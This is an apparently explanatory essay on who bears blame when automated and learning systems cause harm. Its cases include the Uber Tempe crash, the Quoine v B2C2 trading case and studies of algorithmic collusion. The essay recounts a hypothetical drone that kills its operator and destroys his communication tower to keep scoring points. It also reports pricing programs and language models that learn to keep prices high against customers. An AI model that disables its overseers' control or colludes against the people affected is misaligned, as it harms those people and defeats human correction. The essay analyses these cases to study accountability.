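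The countries then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions required consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

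### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system and the organisations behind it.

The Patriot crews were the nearest operators, but they were not blamed. The inquiries looked at the rules and training, and both militaries had reasons not to punish soldiers who had fired in self-defence. A better military example of blame falling on the nearest operator is the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy initially blamed the crew, and that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

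Freedburg (2017), a defence journalist, compared Patriot crews with the drivers of partly automated cars. Both have to switch from watching a computer to taking over from it, and people do this badly at short notice. A year later, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its safety driver failed to take over in time.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an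 unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point, because it had been producing false alarms and Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking. The car was travelling at around 43 miles an hour and covered about 19 metres in that second. It then sounded an alert and began to slow down, 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

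The delay in Uber's software worked as Uber had designed it. Engineers on both systems had to trade missed dangers against false alarms. The Patriot's broad rules classified too many things as threats, while Uber accepted a slower response to real dangers in order to avoid false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for the delay. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

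The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because Vasquez, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency, which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

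Criminal blame was divided much less evenly, and only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed the case, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within weeks of the crash.

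### When an operator deserves blame

Elish's idea can excuse too much, because some operators neglect a duty they understand and could easily carry out. On 17 April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four and injuring eight. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* reports that the general who judged the case found Schmidt had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order" and ignored the rules of engagement. Schmidt received a reprimand and lost $5,672 in pay for dereliction of duty. Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, reports that the investigating board also found failings in the pilots' command, but treated them as contributing factors rather than causes.

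The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, so it would be unfair to blame it as much as Schmidt, who broke his, just because both fired on friendly forces. What an operator could have known also matters. Schmidt had an order to guide him, while the Patriot crew had a wrong symbol on a screen, no reply from the aircraft and a minute to think.

Vasquez is harder to judge. Her whole job was to watch the road, Uber forbade using a phone while driving, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Her lawyers said she was only listening to a television programme, not watching it, while she checked work messages. Even by that account, she was not looking where the car was going. Porter and colleagues' objection to asking drivers to take over within ten seconds does not excuse her, because she was supposed to be watching the whole time.

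But people find it very hard to stay alert while a machine does the driving and hardly ever needs them. Uber could have expected some of its drivers to lose concentration, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed. That reduces Vasquez's blame somewhat and increases Uber's by more. Her negligence was a good reason to prosecute her, but not to ignore Uber's part in the crash. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

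## The drone that attacks its operator: the argument that nobody is responsible

The Patriot crews could hold fire if they doubted their computer. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that removed this check by attacking its operator. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reproduces his account, which he gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, trainers had taught a simulated drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator approving or refusing each strike. The drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused, and it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

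Nobody had run such a test. On 2 June, after the story spread online, the Society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military (reprinted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that any such simulation had taken place (Air Force Times, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible.

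The drone story fits the argument that nobody is responsible better than the Patriot shootdowns do, because the drone works as its trainers built it and the nearest operator is the victim. But the story is invented, so it is not evidence of how often drones would attack their operators.

The score could give the drone a reason to attack. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, finds ten sites, and the operator refuses three. Obeying earns 70 points and destroying everything earns 100. If the penalty for killing the operator is less than 30 points, the drone still scores more by killing the operator than by obeying, and a bigger penalty would not protect the tower. However, the drone gains from silencing the operator only if it may fire when it hears nothing. If every strike needed a "yes", the drone could earn no more points after killing the operator. Someone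 must therefore have decided that silence counted as permission, as well as what earned points. The War Zone raised a similar point when it asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making such attacks impossible.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
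2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for what it does in normal use, and the manufacturer for defects. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is working, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
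4. Neither of them has enough control to be responsible for that behaviour, and nor does anyone else.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and gallops into a small child. Another is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He observes that such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are a normal part of how they work and do not show that a programmer made a mistake. He thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

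*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war and reached a stricter conclusion. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine is a suitable defendant. But he held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

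### The programmer

Sparrow's case for excusing the programmer depends on his definition of autonomy, under which an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect ends it has in some sense chosen. If a machine were autonomous in this way, he argued, blaming its programmers would be as unfair as blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Hamilton's drone is not autonomous in this sense. When its trainers wrote the score, they chose to reward destroying missile sites. Sparrow himself contrasts autonomous agents with those whose actions are determined by the ends of others. A badly written score therefore makes the gap smaller, because the people who wrote it chose the end that the machine pursued.

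It does not close the gap, because those people chose the end but not the means. Matthias's version of the argument survives this objection, since it depends on what the programmer could predict, not on whose end the machine was pursuing. But it fits machines that learn on the job, like the lift, better than it fits this drone. The drone learned in a simulation, where its trainers could watch it and no real operator could be killed. They had seen it attack the operator and had changed the score in response, so they could hardly claim to be surprised when it attacked the operator's link to the drone instead. They would have a better excuse if the drone had gone on learning in the field, though someone would still have had to allow that.

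### The commander

Sparrow argues that armies could insist on holding the commanding officer responsible, but would then sometimes be blaming officers for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The commander in Hamilton's story would control whether to send the drone and how far from friendly forces to fly it, though not the choice of target.

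How far this excuses the commander depends on what the trainers reported. A commander who knew about the simulated attacks and sent the drone anyway is to blame for risking the operator's life. If the trainers had hidden those results, they would be more to blame than the commander, who would have a good excuse. Sparrow's argument works only if thorough tests revealed no problem and everyone passed on what they knew.

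In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among people at different levels. This is a reasonable answer to the moral question, but the law supports it less well, because command responsibility applies to crimes committed by subordinates and a drone cannot commit a crime.

### The machine

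Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Deducting points from the drone was punishment only in the reinforcement learning sense. It led the drone to attack the tower instead of the operator, but gave it no reason to regard either attack as wrong.

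Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that this is true of every system that works purely by optimising. On Sarma's account, an agent must treat some limits as absolute and stop when it is about to cross one. An optimiser converts everything into a single score, so crossing a limit only incurs a penalty, and a large enough reward can outweigh even a very large penalty. Sarma therefore classes such systems, including today's chatbots, as instruments.

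The drone illustrates Sarma's point very well, but the point is harder to extend to every trained model. Training by score shapes a language model, but in use the model does not normally calculate a reward for each possible answer and choose the highest. Sarma treats the mathematics as settling whether training can produce something that works like an absolute limit, though this is partly a question for experiment. It matters less to the question of blame than it seems, because Sparrow also thought that the machine could not be responsible, and ruling out the machine does not affect the arguments about the programmer and the commander.

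### What the authors of a score can foresee

If the people who wrote the score could have foreseen the harm, they lose their best excuse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about incomplete objectives that bears on this. They imagine a world with L features that a person cares about. The person's utility, U, rises with each of them, but resources are limited, so beyond some point improving one feature means sacrificing another. A robot receives a proxy, which is a score that counts only some of the features, and raises it as far as it can. True utility then eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever features the score includes, under these conditions:

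- The score stays the same, and the robot keeps going until it has pushed the score as high as it can go.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edges.
- At least one feature that the score omits can fall far enough.

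For example, suppose a drone's value to its air force is x + y, where x measures destroyed missile sites, which the score counts, and y measures everything the score omits, including the operator's safety. Suppose also that y can be no higher than 10 − x²/4, so each additional unit of x lowers the maximum y by more than the last.

| Score (x) | What the score omits (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
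| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | −15 | −5 |
| 20 | −90 | −70 |

At first, true value rises with the score, from 10 to 11. Beyond a score of 2, every increase lowers true value, although the trainers would see only a drone getting better at its job. The last condition also matters, because if something stopped y from falling below 6, the drone could not score above 4, and the air force would be no worse off than at the start.

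A real drone runs out of missiles and fuel long before it reaches any mathematical limit, so the theorem does not predict that it would attack a tower. But the theorem does give developers reason to expect that whatever they leave out of a score is at risk once a system becomes good enough at raising that score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds that the error in the score can be small. Destroying missile sites is only a means of keeping aircraft safe. In the paper's example, reaching the real goal brings a large reward, M, but then leaves the system in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the score gives even a twentieth of M for remaining at an intermediate step, the system gets a higher average reward by staying there and never pursues the real goal.

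This kind of foresight cannot be enough for blame on its own, because every objective leaves something out and every developer would then be to blame for every harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies suggest a fairer standard. One is to stop the robot from changing anything the score omits, which they admit is difficult. Another is to let a person revise the score, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. They show that this second remedy can guarantee improvement if the robot does not waste resources, if it changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and if the person keeps choosing the features that matter most at the time. They also warn that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to adjust the score. Hamilton's drone twice interfered with its operator's control in this way. A team that left that control unprotected would have neglected the safeguard it needed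 to correct its other mistakes.

### Measuring blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the question of what someone should have foreseen into a calculation. They compare what a person did, a, with something else the person could have done, a′:

blame = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] ÷ N

The symbols are:

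- δ: how much likelier the harm was under a than under a′ (or zero, if it was no likelier)
- c: the cost of each action to the person, which might be money, effort or danger
- N: a number larger than any of the costs, which sets how far cost excuses people (the larger N is, the less it excuses them)

The person's degree of blame is the highest figure that any alternative produces. The calculation includes cost because, for instance, few people would blame Bob for not saving Tom if it would have meant giving up his own life.

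Suppose a team thinks its drone has a 10 per cent chance of attacking its own side if released untested. Testing and repairing it would cut this to 1 per cent, and never releasing it would cut it to zero. Releasing it untested costs the team nothing, testing costs 2 units, and abandoning the drone costs 6. Set N at 10. For a team that releases the drone untested:

- Compared with testing: (0.10 − 0.01) × (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.072
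- Compared with abandoning it: (0.10 − 0) × (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.040

This team's degree of blame is the higher figure, 0.072. A team that tests the drone before release could have reduced the risk further only by abandoning the drone, which would have cost 4 units more. This second team's degree of blame is 0.01 × (10 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.006, so testing cuts the blame to a twelfth without removing it.

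If the careless team believed that the risk was only 0.1 per cent and that testing would only halve it, its blame would shrink to 0.0004. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use probabilities other than the ones people actually believed. They give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart conditions, and say that the right probabilities are the ones the doctor would have had after reading them. Likewise, a team that could have learned the risk from a simulation should not receive less blame because it skipped the simulation.

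This weakens Matthias's third step. The formula requires only a probability for a kind of harm, and people can often estimate that even though, as Matthias rightly says, nobody can predict exactly what a learning machine will do. Hamilton made a vague estimate of this kind when he called the attack plausible.

The comparison is more trustworthy than the numbers, because the choice of N is a matter of judgement and the formula ignores how bad the harm is. It scores a 10 per cent risk of killing the operator the same as a 10 per cent risk of scratching the paint. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blame, so the drone's trainers can be to blame for the operator's death without having intended it. They did not intend it, because they would have trained the drone the same way if it had posed no danger to the operator.

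### Accepting responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that a harm could be nobody's fault even when people are careful, and propose that someone should take responsibility for it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior officer or politician should have to sign a moral "blank check" to hold the post, accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. They compare this to a patient accepting the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

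Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, the promise to accept blame adds nothing, and if not, the promise cannot make blame appropriate, just as people cannot make themselves deserve hatred by announcing that they do. The law sometimes punishes people who were not at fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike war crimes. The commander would also be agreeing to answer for harms that nobody could yet describe. In Hamilton's story, such a promise could lead to the punishment of a commander whose engineers had concealed the simulated attacks.

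The proposal has a practical advantage, because officers who knew they would face punishment would have a strong reason to ask about the tests before sending the drone. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne similarly thinks that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences for bad outcomes. But the incentive comes from the punishment, and strict liability for the organisation would provide much the same incentive without condemning an innocent officer.

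Kiener's own, more modest proposal is that people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they take responsibility for it, before or after the event and without accepting blame. A general could therefore undertake to answer to the operator's family. The obvious weakness is that the general could also decline. Kiener has since defended strict answerability, which applies to people whether or not they volunteer and whether or not they were at fault. On this view, AI harms leave an abundance of responsible people and no gap. But many people can owe explanations without anyone being to blame, so Kiener and Sparrow are partly talking about different things.

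Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they design, somewhat as parents are with their children, and should take responsibility for what those systems do even when they themselves are not at fault. He is partly right, since an engineer who felt nothing about the operator's death would seem callous. The argument is weaker for someone who wrote one small part of the drone's software and left the company years ago. It could also place the moral burden on individual engineers while their employer keeps the profits.

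### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them, because anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame, however autonomous the machine was. A gap can arise only when everyone behaved well, and Königs thinks people can live with that.

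In his reply, Champagne argues that Königs contradicts himself. In Champagne's view, holding people responsible is good, so being unable to do so is bad by definition, and a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly an argument about words. Even if every gap is a problem to some degree, the problem could be small.

Huzeyfe Demirtas compares a military AI to an arrow. A soldier who takes every reasonable precaution before shooting is not responsible if the arrow kills the wrong person, and nobody thinks that arrows create a special moral problem. Champagne objects that an arrow goes astray, whereas an autonomous machine can do harm while working properly. Misspecification differs from malfunction in the same way, so his objection should be strongest here. But Champagne also holds that a robot was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer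 had some input into what it did. Hamilton's drone was pursuing points that its trainers had awarded, so it does not meet Champagne's standard for autonomy. His argument may apply to robots that choose their own ends, but he concedes that nobody has built one.

Königs has the stronger argument about this drone, and even Matthias gives it some support. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that in such cases society blames nobody and shares the cost. People already accept that some losses are nobody's fault, and so does Sparrow, but only for accidents. He would object if an army adopted a weapon that typically killed people without anyone being responsible, because the army would have chosen to create those gaps in responsibility.

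Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's readiness to prevent harm). People who disagree about whether anyone is responsible can therefore easily be discussing different gaps. An inquiry could meet the demand for accountability by explaining to the operator's family and the public why the drone attacked, without finding anyone culpable. A court could also convict an officer without anyone learning what was wrong with the drone's scoring.

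Matthias now puts more weight on who has power than on whether a machine's behaviour can be predicted. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Following the objective back to its authors

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that somebody is always responsible, because a person chooses what a machine-learning system optimises before it learns anything. He divides the making and use of a system into layers: writing the objective, choosing the training data and methods, deploying the system, giving it instructions, and overseeing it. Each layer adds a human intention. He proposes that courts trace the harm back through the layers and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how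 much each could have foreseen.

Hilbert explicitly applies this to reward hacking. If a system does something unexpected while pursuing a goal that a human gave it, he writes, the human is more responsible, not less. He thinks the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that did not come from human input, and he says no existing system can do this.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that the machine's actions reflect its own ends, but a weaker answer to Matthias. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense for people to deny intending the means they take to their chosen end. But the trainers chose only the end, and the means came from the drone's learning process. A chain of intentions leading back to the trainers shows that they helped to cause the death, but whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have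 foreseen. Hilbert's own test includes foreseeability, so his chain helps investigators decide whom to question more than whom to blame.

Sarma reaches a similar conclusion by starting with the machine, arguing that if an optimiser cannot be governed by norms, the people around it must carry all the accountability. Sarma adds that when AI speeds up the work and managers allow less time to check it, human reviewers begin to approve it automatically, so the only part of the system capable of judgement stops exercising it. An operator who had to approve hundreds of strikes an hour would be a poor safeguard even if the drone never attacked the tower.

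Neither paper explains how to divide the blame when many people shape one objective. Suppose a headquarters decides to judge missions by the number of missile sites destroyed. A contractor turns this into points, another firm builds a simulation in which operators rarely refuse a strike, and a safety engineer adds the penalty for killing the operator. An officer, worried about enemy jamming, lets the drone continue when it loses contact. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they create an objective that rewards attacking the tower, which none of these people chose.

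Hilbert's test gives each of them a small share, because none had a specific intention and each could foresee only part of the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same difficulty with fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. If each expects the others to overfish anyway, holding back would make little difference, so each has a low degree of blame, even though the group could easily have prevented the collapse.

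The same calculation applies to the drone's five contributors. Suppose the air force will fix the objective only if at least two of them object, objecting costs nothing, and all five stay silent. Each reasonably thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that exactly one of the others will object, the only case in which their own objection would be decisive. Each therefore has a degree of blame of 0.1. As a group, they could have guaranteed the fix, so the group's degree of blame is 1. The five individual figures add up to only 0.5, and the formula assigns the other half to nobody. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an earlier measure of how blame spreads through a group might help, but say that the question needs more research.

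This is a responsibility gap of a kind, but the machine's autonomy did not create it. A committee that wrote a bad rulebook for human soldiers could produce the same gap. The remedy would be to make one person responsible for examining the whole objective, with the power to reject it, so that someone could be blamed for a foreseeable flaw.

Hilbert concedes that each party's share of responsibility is unsettled and turns to ways of paying for the harm. American law on toxic waste can make each contributor pay its share of the clean-up unless it shows that it should not. A tax on every dose of vaccine pays for a compensation fund, and about 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the family of Hamilton's operator quickly, without waiting for a court to divide responsibility between the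 headquarters and the contractors. It would not tell the family who was responsible and what their reasons were, which Sparrow thought the family was owed.

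## Trading and pricing programs: whose knowledge and intent count

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a program that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price. The program did exactly what it was written to do. The court had to decide what the programmer knew when he wrote the rule, and whether the sale should stand.

### The 10-bitcoin price

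Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people could trade two cryptocurrencies, ether and bitcoin. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. Its "Quoter" program set these offers using prices on other exchanges.

B2C2, an English company, was another market-maker. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software, which calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software would have stopped if there were too few orders to calculate from, so Boonen gave it a fallback price. He first chose a very high figure, then cut it to 50 bitcoin for one ether, and then to 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

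On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. The exchange's software then calculated from the few remaining prices that two customers who had borrowed ether, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. Soon the cheapest ether on offer was B2C2's, at 10 bitcoin per unit or slightly less.

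In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar and Tomita did not have that much bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible".

The Quoter program had stopped working because of a human oversight, but the other two programs followed their rules. Quoine's rule is closer to a misspecified objective than Boonen's, since buying at the best available price protects a customer only while there are sensible prices to choose from. Boonen's rule did what he wanted, which was to keep his software running and protect B2C2 if somebody unexpectedly accepted the fallback price.

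### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known, but only if that side behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these contracts until the programs had made them. If the court had considered only what people knew at the moment of the trade, anyone who traded by computer would have been immune to this defence.

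Four of the five judges therefore looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. It could not develop responses of its own, so its behaviour came from his choices. The majority asked whether he had written the program when he knew, or a reasonable person in his position would have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen the particular mistake, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets", but he needed to have had that kind of mistake in mind.

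The majority also counted anything B2C2 learned later, up to the moment of the trade. Otherwise a trader could discover that a program was exploiting other people's errors and profit by leaving it running.

B2C2 won on this test. The trial judge had found that Boonen knew an empty order book would trigger the fallback price, but thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it and never considered in detail how that might happen. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, though he admitted he found this part of the case the most troubling. The majority agreed with him. They added that Pulsar and Tomita had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the contract, and had not been mistaken about the price. Quoine was liable, and the courts left the amount of damages to a later stage.

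### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and proposed asking what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to matter, and that someone who had planned to exploit the breakdown would be unlikely to report it. Mance took the email as proof that B2C2 had recognised the error at once, and concluded that the company should not keep the money.

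Mance's rule separates whether the programmer did anything wrong from whether his company should keep the gain, while the majority's test joins the two questions. Boonen may well have done nothing wrong, but that does not mean B2C2 should keep 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The majority's rule is more predictable, though, and it left the loss with Quoine, whose oversight had caused the trouble and whose terms ruled out reversals. Undoing trades can also hurt other people. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges by the time Quoine stepped in, although nobody argued that those sales prevented a reversal. On these facts Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

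### If the program had learned its price

The majority's rule applies to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to "have a mind of its own". Many AI systems fit neither description well. A trained neural network can be deterministic in the court's sense, because it can give the same output for the same input every time, even though nobody wrote its responses.

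Suppose B2C2 had rewarded a program for profit, and the program had learned in simulated markets to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever orders were scarce. Boonen would not have chosen that price, so an inquiry into what he knew when he wrote the code would reveal little. B2C2 might then win more easily than it did in 2020, even though its program had learned to exploit the kind of mistake the test is meant to address.

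Parts of the majority's reasoning would limit this. If B2C2 had read the program's records and noticed the pattern, that knowledge would count. The court also treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. It would be harder to apply these rules to a company that innocently failed to test its program. A judge might decide that a reasonable developer would have run the tests, but Quoine would still have to show that B2C2 had behaved unconscionably. Computer-hacking law also depends on intent and raises a similar problem.

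Mance's rule would work just as well for the learning program, because it depends on the trade rather than the code. But it only works when the price looks absurd to a trader. If a program learned to charge 10 per cent too much, no trader would be alarmed by the price.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how such overcharging could arise. They simulated two firms selling rival products. A separate program set each firm's prices and was rewarded only for that firm's profit. The programs started with no information about the market, no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

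They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program could charge any of 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous round, so it could find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. After every round it revised the estimate for the price it had just charged:

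new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The symbols are:

- Q(s, a): the estimated long-run profit from charging price a in situation s
- π: the profit the program has just made
- max Q(s′, a′): the best estimate in the table for the next situation, s′
- α: how far a single round can shift an estimate
- δ: how much the program values the next round compared with this one (0.95 in the main experiment)

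The programs began by choosing prices at random and came to rely more and more on their estimates. The researchers measured the result by comparing the average profit, π̄, with the profit the firms would make in ordinary one-round competition, πᴺ, and the profit they would make if they priced together as a monopoly, πᴹ:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If a firm would earn £100 by competing and £200 by colluding perfectly, a Δ of 0.85 means it earns £185. In the experiment, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of settings for how the programs learned and explored. In one representative setting, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

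High prices alone might mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the price war ended within five to seven rounds. The undercutting program ended up worse off more than 95 per cent of the time.

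When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not punish a price cut, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Profits also fell steeply when the programs gave much less weight to future profits. This is strong evidence that punishment was keeping prices up. Economists normally require such a scheme of rewards and punishments before they call high prices collusion.

The CoastRunners boat disappointed the people who trained it, but a firm that rewards its program for profit and gets it has no reason to be disappointed. The objective is misspecified only from the point of view of the customers, who had no part in writing it. The people who could correct it are less likely to do so because they gain from it.

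### How realistic the experiments are

Calvano and colleagues' programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings they needed 850,000 rounds on average, which would take years in a shop that changed its prices every few minutes. Firms could train their programs in simulations beforehand, but cooperation depended heavily on the particular partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Critics have pointed out that a competitor could easily exploit such a program while it is learning.

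Language models don't need the long training because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in a similar market and told each in plain language to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the competitor was a computer. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

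Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Models whose instructions repeated that they should focus on long-term profit earned close to monopoly profits. Models told that a lower price could sell more units charged less, though still above the competitive level. The first group also mentioned price wars more often in their written reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more.

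A manager who typed the first version would probably see nothing wrong with it. The model's tendency to avoid price wars came from its training, so its developer was also partly responsible for the outcome, though nobody yet knows which part of the training produced that tendency. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models selling several products divided the market between them, again cooperating in a way that harmed customers.

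These are still simulations, with few sellers and simplified customers. Fish and colleagues found similar results when they added random noise, gave the firms different levels of demand, mixed different pricing programs and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. These tests answer some of the objections, but they cannot show how often real shops behave this way. Fish and colleagues also cite research showing that profit margins grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This is weak evidence of collusion, since a firm might raise its margins by understanding its customers better.

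A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues is more informative. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software. If the software had only helped each station to understand its customers, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it, and they could not see how it worked.

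### Why there may be no wrongdoer

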